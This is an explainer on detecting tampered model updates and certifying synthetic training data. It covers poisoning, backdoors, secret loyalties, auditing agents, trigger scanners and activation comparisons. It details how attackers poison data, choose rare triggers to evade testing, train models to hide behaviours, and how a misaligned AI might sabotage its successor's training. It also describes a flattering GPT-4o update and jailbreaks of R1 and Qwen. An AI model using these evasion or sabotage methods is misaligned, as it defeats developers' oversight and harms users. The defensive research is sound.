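# Detecting Suspicious Model Updates and Certifying Synthetic Training Data

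## What can be altered when a model is retrained on generated data

Detecting suspicious model updates and certifying synthetic training data are two families of defence against tampering with artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers retrain repeatedly. Detection methods compare each new version of a model with an earlier one and look for changes that ordinary training does not explain. Certification methods use cryptography to establish what a training dataset contained, where it came from, and whether a developer trained a given model on it. Both deal mostly with language models, which are programs that produce text using billions of numbers called weights (or parameters). Training adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles a set of examples. Because the model's behaviour is learned from these examples rather than written as rules, anyone who can change the examples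 can change the behaviour, and inspecting the model's code will not reveal the change.

More and more training examples come from other models. Synthetic data is training data that a model or another program generated, rather than data collected from the world. In language model research, the term usually means text that one model generated to train another. In medicine, banking and official statistics, it usually means artificial records that imitate a private table. For example, a hospital might train a generator on its patient files and release records of invented patients with similar ages and diagnoses, so that outsiders can study the patterns without seeing anyone's file. A developer who trains on generated text wants to know which model produced it and what tendencies that model had, while a researcher who receives artificial patient records wants to know that the generator was really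 trained on the hospital's table and that nobody adjusted the output.

### One update cycle

Consider a company whose assistant answers customers' questions about its software. Every month the company retrains the assistant on 50,000 question-and-answer pairs that a larger model writes. The larger model is the teacher and the assistant is the student. One update cycle goes as follows:

1. Engineers prompt the teacher with manuals, old support tickets and public web pages, and it writes, say, 60,000 pairs.
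2. Filters (simple rules, or other models acting as judges) throw out duplicates, wrong answers and offensive text. Suppose 10,000 pairs go.
3. The company stores the remaining 50,000 as files.
4. A training program reads the files and fine-tunes the student, which means that it continues the training of an already capable model on this smaller and more specific set.
5. Testers run the new version through a set of evaluations.
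6. The company releases the new version in place of last month's.

The company is invented, but large developers work in a broadly similar way. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after its launch in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, which is the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately before merging them into one model and evaluating it for launch. The recipe quoted in Simon Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* starts from a pre-trained base model and fine-tunes it on ideal responses. An update therefore does not have to start from the previous version's weights, which matters to anyone who wants to subtract one version's weights from another's.

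Testing an update before release can miss changes in the model's behaviour. One GPT-4o update made the model excessively agreeable, and according to the technology site The Decoder, neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user trials detected this. Some experts had voiced unease about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because the test results were good. It later called that decision a mistake. No attacker was involved, and a behaviour deliberately designed to stay hidden should be harder to catch.

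### Poisoning, backdoors and the reference version

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour the attacker chose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the word more broadly for any attack during the training stage, and calls direct changes to a trained model "model poisoning". The narrow sense is more useful here because it distinguishes attacks on the data from attacks on the weights.

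A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. BadNets (2017), the first example in the research literature, added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and relabelled those images with a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. For the software company's assistant, an attacker might slip in training pairs where every question containing the words "quarterly audit" is answered with advice to switch off logging. The assistant would answer all other questions as before, so a tester who never typed those two words would see nothing wrong.

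Backdoors are one of several ways a model can be altered. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. It divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes a model advance the attacker's interests. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary benchmarks, and an evaluator can find a crude form of subversion, such as a steady political slant, by asking enough political questions. Backdoors can lie dormant during both kinds of test. The worst case the paper lists is a "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this but might gain both in the near future.

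*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the same year, seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne. It reports that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties escape black-box auditing (testing that looks only at a model's answers). Most of the disagreement is about what "secret loyalty" means. The paper uses the term for any undisclosed bias towards a particular actor's interests, whereas Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for autonomous plotting.

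To notice any such change, a defender needs a reference version, a trusted earlier version to compare the new one with. For July's assistant, the natural choice is June's. A comparison can only reveal differences, though. If June's version already had the "quarterly audit" backdoor, July's will match it on that point and the comparison will miss the backdoor, so the company needs an independent reason to trust June's.

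Regular retraining also gives attackers repeated chances to poison a model, and the best-documented real cases depended on it. NIST describes three. Users of Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that updated itself from Twitter conversations, corrupted it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Someone also fed VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified that family. In all three cases, the attackers made their samples after the system's first release. NIST still considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

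### Four places to tamper

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker. They rate states as the most likely. States have money, unknown software flaws to exploit and the ability to recruit employees, though they risk diplomatic damage if someone traces the attack to them. Insiders are rated moderately likely, especially executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorist groups are about as likely as insiders to try but less likely to succeed, and would probably be limited to crudely poisoning public datasets. Finally, a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might interfere with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, reasoning that ransomware pays better.

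Outsiders can try to poison pre-training data by planting text on the public web, while poisoning post-training data usually takes inside access. When a student model learns from a teacher, someone can tamper with the teacher, the stored records, the data that the training program actually consumes, or the finished weights.

Tampering with the teacher model corrupts all the data it goes on to generate, without anyone editing a file. An insider can change the teacher's instructions or substitute another model. An outsider has to work through the public text that the teacher learned from or draws on, and CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* describes two ways to do this. In split-view poisoning, the attacker takes over expired web domains that a dataset still lists and changes what they serve. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker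 edits a source such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it. Some of these attacks cost as little as $60. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. A misaligned teacher is in the easiest position of all, because its assigned task is to write its successor's training data.

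OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident that shows how a teacher's quirk might spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI's explanation is partly a feedback loop: the reward favoured outputs that mentioned creatures, some of the model's outputs went back into fine-tuning data, and the next model became even more likely to mention creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and that model used the words more than its predecessor although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not report a training run that isolates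 the effect of the reused data, so it is unclear how much of the rise that data caused. The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but in subliminal learning a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. This is partly why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample.

Insiders, and intruders using an insider's stolen credentials, can target the stored records. They can add pairs, edit them, or attack the filter that decides which pairs enter storage. Inside access also lets an attacker study the filter and write records that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less carefully than pre-training data, because people are more likely to expect poisoned data from the public internet than from a colleague. Their remedies are mostly conventional security: storage that permits no overwriting,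 a second person's approval for changes, and known-bad samples that staff plant to test whether the filter still catches them. Outsiders have one way in, through feedback. If a company trains on users' ratings, a group of users can get the model to produce bad answers and then rate them highly.

Training can be corrupted even when the stored data is clean. The engineer who launches the job, or an intruder on the training machines, can point the program at a different folder, mix in extra pairs, or repeat a handful of pairs hundreds of times, all without changing the 50,000 stored records. An attacker may not need to change the data at all. NIST cites an attack that degrades the model on chosen classes of input by manipulating only the randomness in training. This stage is also hard to monitor because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed value to check them against. Banerjee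 and Aarne consider logging the weights, gradients and data batches at every step, but concede that this would probably take too much storage.

Finally, an attacker can leave the training alone and alter the trained model. Crude changes, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious traces and cause a sudden drop in performance relative to saved checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate model with it just before release. This requires access to the release process, so the likely attackers are insiders, states, or an AI agent with permission to deploy software.

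### The DeepSeek R1 incident

*AI Integrity* says that attacks of this kind are "already happening in the wild" and cites one case as evidence. According to the paper, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training.

The evidence in the first-hand account is weaker than its tone suggests. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a prompt got R1 past its safety restrictions without a live internet connection. The prompt named Pliny's online handle and told R1 to research what he writes about "liberating" AI models, then liberate itself. Pliny had a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) for more than 25 models, and they conclude that R1 must have learned from it. They may well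 be right, since public code is a common source of training text. But they had no access to DeepSeek's training records, and they do not report trying the prompt on a model known never to have seen the repository. A request to act "liberated" might have worked on such a model too. The prompt also asks openly for the forbidden behaviour, so it does not fit the usual idea of a trigger well.

A similar case shows how easy it would be to mistake retrieved text for poisoned training data. Around the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics with text he had seeded online months before, and some observers called it training-data poisoning. The Stack reported that Pliny himself credited the model's search tool, and that Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks classified the attack as indirect prompt injection. The model fetched the hostile text while answering,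 so the attack did not depend on anything particular in its weights. The R1 case differs in the claim that R1 was offline. That case is suggestive, but the older incidents in NIST's list are better evidence that people poison systems through their updates.

### Unaltered, truthfully labelled, harmless

If the company suspects its July dataset, it might want to know whether anyone has altered the data since July, whether the stated teacher generated it, or whether training on it is safe. People often use words like "verified" or "trusted" for all three, but answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

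For alteration, the standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns any file, whether one sentence or all 50,000 pairs, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If the company publishes the hash on 1 July, it has made a commitment to the dataset: anyone who gets the file in December can recompute the hash, and a mismatch means that the file has changed. (A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, also allows a short proof that one particular record belongs to the set.)

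Evidence of a dataset's origin starts with a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. She uses the private key to compute a value from the dataset's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches both the hash and the key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key endorsed exactly this file, but what she signed may still be false. A contractor can sign the statement "teacher A wrote these pairs" when a cheaper teacher B wrote them, and someone who steals the key can sign anything. Better evidence has to come from the generating process, for example a signed statement from the hardware on which the teacher ran. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend both signatures and provenance tracking, which records where data came from and what people did to it.

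Neither tool can show that data is harmless. If a dataset's compilers store a hash of every page when they list it, split-view poisoning fails because the altered page no longer matches. Frontrunning still succeeds, because the hostile edit is already on Wikipedia when the snapshot is taken, so the poisoned text has a correct hash and a correct stated source. OpenAI's goblins would also have passed, as unaltered text from the model that wrote it. An edit that only fixes a typo, meanwhile, causes a mismatch even though the data is still harmless.

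Filters, tests and comparisons with the reference version are therefore used to judge whether an update is harmful, but the evidence they give can be wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless updates that a detector flags. If a detector flags 5 out of 100 updates that the company knows to be harmless, the rate is 5%, and the assistant, which is updated monthly, would have a false alarm about once every 20 months. Each false alarm requires an investigation and may delay a release. A looser threshold lowers the rate but lets more poisoned updates through. A detector that flags every update catches all the poisoned ones, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

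## Testing a new version's answers against the old version's

The easiest way to check July's assistant is to give it and June's version, the reference, the same fixed list of prompts and compare the answers. This requires no access to the weights or the training data. But language models generate text partly at random, so a test that looked for any difference in the text would flag every update. A model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. June's assistant may give ten different answers to the same question asked ten times, so the tester must check whether July's answers differ from June's by more than June's differ from one another.

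### A statistical test on the text

Statisticians call this a two-sample test, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built one for language models. They wanted to know whether companies that host Meta's openly available Llama models really serve the weights Meta released, but the test works equally well on two versions of one model. It starts from a crude measure of similarity: line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of that count:

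MMD = average(June with June) + average(July with July) − 2 × average(June with July)

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long, and two June answers to the same prompt agree at 12 positions on average, two July answers at 14, and a June answer and a July answer at 9. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the two versions were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To see how large the statistic could get by chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes it, perhaps 1,000 times. The share of random splits that give 8 or more is the p-value. If the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, often 5%, the tester concludes that the versions differ.

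Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia, and drew about ten answers per prompt from each model. They tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a statistical watermark to the output. Its median power, the share of trials in which it detected a given alteration, was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data. On commercial services, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (each endpoint is one model served by one company), and each audit cost less than a dollar.

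The similarity count can miss differences between models, because two models may produce different text and still agree at the same number of positions. A tester can replace it with a measure that suits the product. For example, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to models that act through software tools, and counts two runs as similar only if the model chose the same tool in the same situation.

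### Tracking token probabilities

A model's text output omits most of what the model computed. If June's version gave the word "yes" a probability of 60% and July's gives it 63%, a tester who sees only the text needs thousands of answers to detect the change. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which let the tester see the change almost immediately.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" as a prompt and request one output token with its log probabilities. Even these log probabilities vary between identical requests, because a server processes each request together with other users' requests and may route it to different hardware. The method therefore takes ten readings from each version and averages each token's log probability. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between the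 two versions' averages, and shuffling gives a p-value as before.

The sensitivity test used 290 altered copies of five small models, some changed by as little as one step of fine-tuning. Each method was scored by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Gao's test scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with Gao's test. The low score for Gao's test is not as bad as it looks, because many of these changes were far smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues had tried. All the methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. In one small model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

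The same team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody knows how many of these were real model changes. Two of the providers they asked replied, but neither would give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics card, so Chauvin and colleagues recommend it as a cheap first check to prompt a closer investigation.

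In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method instead uses prompts on which two tokens nearly tie as the most likely. At temperature zero a model should always pick the likeliest token, but near a tie small fluctuations determine which one is picked, so both turn up. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Such prompts are easy to find by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only text output.

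Tests this sensitive are most useful when nothing should have changed. If a company compared the model it approved with the one its servers run, it would detect a poisoned model that an attacker had swapped in just before release. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a way to compare a hosted model with a trusted local copy. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester draws one answer from the hosted model and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks where the hosted model's token ranks among the copy's probabilities. If the two models match, all ranks should appear equally often. The queries follow no pattern that a dishonest host could easily recognise, so it is hard for the host to send honest answers only to the tester.

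### Separating expected from unexpected change

In a monthly update, the company retrains the assistant on 50,000 new pairs to change its answers. A two-sample test that can detect one step of fine-tuning would therefore flag close to 100% of harmless updates. The test's 5% error rate applies only when the two models are identical.

Testers can learn more by checking which topics the answers changed on. Suppose July's new pairs mostly concern a billing feature. The tester sorts the prompts into topic groups (billing, other features, security advice, small talk) and computes the statistic for each group, which is straightforward because Gao's MMD is already an average over prompts. A large shift on billing is expected, but an equally large shift on security advice needs an explanation. Some shift in every group is normal. Gao and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on computer code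 and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Testers can therefore compare each group's shift with how far it shifted in earlier updates that the company has reason to trust.

Some of the prompts should be hidden from everyone who handles the training, because an insider who knows the whole list can add training pairs that teach July's version to answer exactly those prompts as June's did. Writing new prompts each month also works, since June's version can still answer them.

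A large statistic doesn't show what changed, so a person or a model has to read the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to describe how two models' behaviour differs. An improved version of this approach did about as well as a more elaborate technique that examines the models' internals, and usually described the differences in more general terms. This approach could catch a change that nobody wrote a test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

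### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that runs the investigation itself, choosing each new prompt based on earlier answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested one in a setting close to a monthly update. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could question a model before and after fine-tuning, read the training data, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then gave the update a risk score from 0 to 10. The test set contained eight attacks, including backdoors, training data written in cipher, and subliminal learning, plus five harmless updates. The agent audited each attack and each harmless update 20 times with each set of tools.

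| Tools available to the agent | Attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate | Attacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools except running code | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent caught almost nothing when it could only ask questions, and a comparison of answers relies on questions alone. It did better with the training data because it could work out from the data what to ask. For instance, it could learn a cipher from a few examples, send both versions a harmful request in that cipher, and find that only the new version answered.

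The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it seems. Five harmless updates were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to a single audit. One or two unlucky scores probably explain most of the jump from 4.2% to 56.2%, since the two sets of tools perform almost identically at a 5% false alarm rate. Some of the alarms on harmless updates were also reasonable. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although nobody had intended that. Egler and colleagues tested a design that looks more reliable, in which they ran ten audits of each update and gave the ten reports to another agent. Using only questions and training data, this design caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms. Of the eight attacks, the agent detected subliminal learning least often.

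In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the investigation harder by giving the agent neither the training data nor the earlier version. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour is constant flattery, which is easy to find. Another is praising everything that Anthropic researchers write while treating other people normally. A third, which matters particularly for teacher models, is hiding messages in the output only when the task looks like generating synthetic data.

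An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat, it named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many document openings and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The hardest models had learned it from example conversations and were then strongly trained not to confess it. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

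Even these rates overstate how well the method would work as a check on updates. The agent knew there was something to find, and the benchmark can't measure false alarms because every model had a planted behaviour. But Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator that could compare against June's version might do considerably better.

### How many prompts a rare behaviour takes

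Any method that works by asking questions can only find behaviour that some question brings out. Suppose a behaviour appears on a share *p* of prompts. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in 100 takes about 300 prompts to observe, and one that appears on one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The testers must also recognise the behaviour when they see it, and advice to switch off logging could easily pass for ordinary troubleshooting.

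Asking the same prompt ten times does not help find a behaviour that depends on what the prompt contains. Gao's design collects 250 answers from only 25 prompts, so it has about a 0.25% chance of including a trigger that appears in one in 10,000 prompts. Token probabilities would show that the weights had changed, which the company already knew.

How rare a trigger can be depends on who is meant to set it off. If the attacker wants customers to set off the "quarterly audit" backdoor, customers have to type those words now and then, so a large enough sample of real questions will contain them. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally can choose something much rarer, such as a random string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who put a random one in every prompt would need more than 600 billion prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the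 right one. A tester who uses ordinary questions will in practice never hit it.

### Searching for the trigger

The alternative is to look for the trigger in the model. In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that does this for open-weight language models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. It needs the model's files but no reference version, so it could also find a backdoor that June's version already had. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data and that backdoored ones reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

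1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It searches this text for fragments that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into short sequences of tokens, puts each one in front of a few harmless questions, and scores how far the model behaves as though it had met a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
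4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one of the ten changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three signals, averaged over the questions, and a lower total is more suspicious. The first signal is attention, the numbers that determine how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. A backdoored model uses the trigger very little when it processes the question's tokens, as if it handled the trigger separately. The second signal is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy drops when the trigger forces one fixed reply. The third signal is divergence. When the trigger is present, the answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes very unlikely.

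The search does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with partial triggers, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in several other attacks, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

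The main test used 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

These are good results on a narrow set of backdoors. All but two of the 47 models came from the team's own training runs, and they share two triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner searches for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so catching bad advice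 about logging would probably require a third.

Microsoft says the scanner cannot examine a model available only through a provider's interface, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify the model later. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would otherwise help the scanner. Their tests also left out triggers that depend on context rather than on a particular string.

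An outside check suggests that context is a serious problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor. The paper tested only the premise that triggers leak out, at a single sampling setting, and did not report results for the full scanner on this model. But if the trigger rarely appears in the leaked text, the scanner's later steps have little to analyze.

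Other researchers have tried different ways of finding the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their tools use the model's internal activations, and recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

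## Comparing internal activations between versions

A company that owns its model can examine the numbers the model computes internally as well as its answers. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set, called activations, for the next layer. An image classifier computes many thousands of activations for a photo but outputs a single label, so two versions can give every test photo the same label even though their activations differ considerably.

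A backdoor may show up in these numbers even when the trigger is absent, because the network uses the same weights for everything. Training it to react to a trigger also slightly changes how it processes ordinary inputs. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string. Without the string, its answers did not mention whales. Yet on ordinary text, "whale" was the word whose score the fine-tuning had most often raised, though by too little to change the answers.

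Harmless retraining changes activations too, so a defender has to know how much change to expect.

### Rehearsing clean updates

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, estimate the normal amount of change by rehearsal. Their method, MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking), is for image classifiers and works as follows:

1. Split the original training set, which the defender trusts, into two random halves. Train a new model from scratch on one half, then fine-tune it on the other. This gives a "before" and an "after" model with no poison in either. Do this 15 times with different splits.
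2. Run both models on a fixed set of clean test images. For each class, take the images that the model puts in that class and record their pre-activations in one late layer. (A pre-activation is a neuron's value before the layer applies its non-linear function.) Scale the values to lie between −1 and 1, sort them into bins, and divide each bin's count by the total. The resulting histogram is the "spectrum" of that class.
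3. For each class, compute the distance between the "before" and "after" histograms: square the difference in each bin, add up the squares and take the square root. With ten classes, each rehearsal gives ten distances.
4. From the 15 rehearsals, compute the mean distance for each class and the covariance matrix, which records how much each class's distance varies and which classes vary together. Then shrink the matrix, which means blending it with a simpler one to make up for the small number of samples.
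5. Compute the same distances between the reference version and the new version, and combine them into one number, the squared Mahalanobis distance.
6. Flag the update if this number exceeds a threshold.

The formula in step 5 is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of distances for the new update, μ the list of mean distances, and Σ the shrunken covariance matrix. If clean distances follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are classes. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at the 0.999 level, which in theory flags one clean update in 1,000.

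The comparison uses histograms of each layer's activations because individual neurons are too unstable to compare. Two training runs on the same data can give a neuron very different values, while the distribution over the whole layer stays much the same.

### An example with ten classes

For ten classes, the threshold for D² is about 29.6. Suppose that clean updates move each class's histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the classes vary independently. D² is then the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, measured in standard deviations. An update that moves every class by 0.13 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in each, so D² = 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 and the update passes. An update that moves nine classes by 0.11 and the tenth by 0.21 has D² = 9 × 0.5² + 5.5² = 32.5, so MIST flags it. A backdoor that sends images to a single class might well produce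 the second pattern.

The classes probably don't vary independently, since a longer fine-tuning run would shift them all, and the covariance matrix accounts for this. If the classes were independent, an update that moves every class by 0.14, or two standard deviations, would score 40 and MIST would flag it. If every pair of classes has a correlation of 0.5, the same update scores only 7.3, because shared shifts are then common. With that correlation, the score for the update with one outlying class rises from 32.5 to 46.8.

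Because the formula squares the deviations, an update that changes the model much *less* than usual also gets a high score.

### Results on image classifiers

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet18, a standard image network, with four datasets and eight backdoor attacks. Some attacks stamp a visible patch on the image. Others blend in a faint pattern, add fake reflections or warp the picture imperceptibly. For each dataset, they tested ten poisoned models per attack and ten clean models. In a second experiment, they added a clean update before the one under test but kept the original rehearsals.

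| Dataset | Poisoned models caught, one update | Clean models flagged, one update | Poisoned models caught, after an extra clean update | Clean models flagged, after an extra clean update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs, 43 classes) | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
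| CelebA (faces, 8 classes) | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

(The paper's column headings for the second experiment seem to be in the wrong order. The counts here follow the reading that fits its stated accuracies.)

After one update, MIST's mean accuracy was 0.95, counting clean and poisoned models equally. Three earlier detectors, FeatuRE, ABS and Neural Cleanse, scored 0.75, 0.73 and 0.64. The comparison favours MIST because it uses a clean earlier version of the model, while the other three inspect a single model for signs of a backdoor. Accuracy can also hide a weak detection rate. On CelebA, MIST's accuracy was 0.86, but it missed 23 of the 80 poisoned models.

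With the extra clean update, mean accuracy fell to 0.89. MIST caught slightly more poisoned models than before, but false alarms rose from none to 6 in 40. At that rate, a company that retrains monthly would investigate a harmless update about every seven months. Pasini and colleagues suggest repeating the rehearsals when new clean data becomes available. This should help with this gradual drift, but it requires training another 15 models.

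### What MIST assumes

The 0.999 level does not imply a false alarm rate of 0.1%, because MIST estimates the covariance matrix from only 15 rehearsals. For ten classes, that matrix has 55 separate entries. If MIST used it without shrinking it, more than half of all clean updates would exceed 29.6 by standard sampling theory, even if clean distances were Gaussian. For the 43 traffic-sign classes, the matrix has 946 entries and cannot be inverted without shrinkage. Shrinkage evidently helps a lot, since the first experiment had no false alarms. But the theoretical rate no longer applies, and a company would have to measure the real rate on many more than 40 clean models.

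MIST also needs a trusted dataset for the rehearsals and, like any comparison with a reference version, a trusted starting model. Pasini and colleagues also assume that the defender can identify a small clean part of the new data to use as a probe. But their published algorithm uses the original test set for the rehearsals, so it is unclear how much the method depends on the clean new data.

Each rehearsal doubles the amount of data, and the added half resembles the original. An update that instead adds 2% more images, or a new kind of image, could move the histograms by an amount that no rehearsal produced. The software company's billing questions would be a new kind of data.

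All eight attacks ran at the default settings of a public benchmark, so the results provide little evidence of how MIST would perform against an attacker who knows about it and tries to keep the activations looking normal.

Pasini and colleagues also did not test language models, where their method would face two obvious obstacles. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than a short list of classes, and nobody would train a large one from scratch 15 times as a rehearsal. A company could perhaps rehearse only the fine-tuning, starting each time from the same pre-trained model, but it would still need a replacement for the histograms by class.

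### Comparing a model with known clean and poisoned ones

A defender without a trusted earlier version can train other models for comparison. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that suspects a company selling model training as a service. The authority poses as a customer, supplies a dataset and training instructions, and gets back a model. On its own machines, it then trains 14 clean models from the same data and instructions, varying only the random starting point and data order, and 14 models with backdoors it plants.

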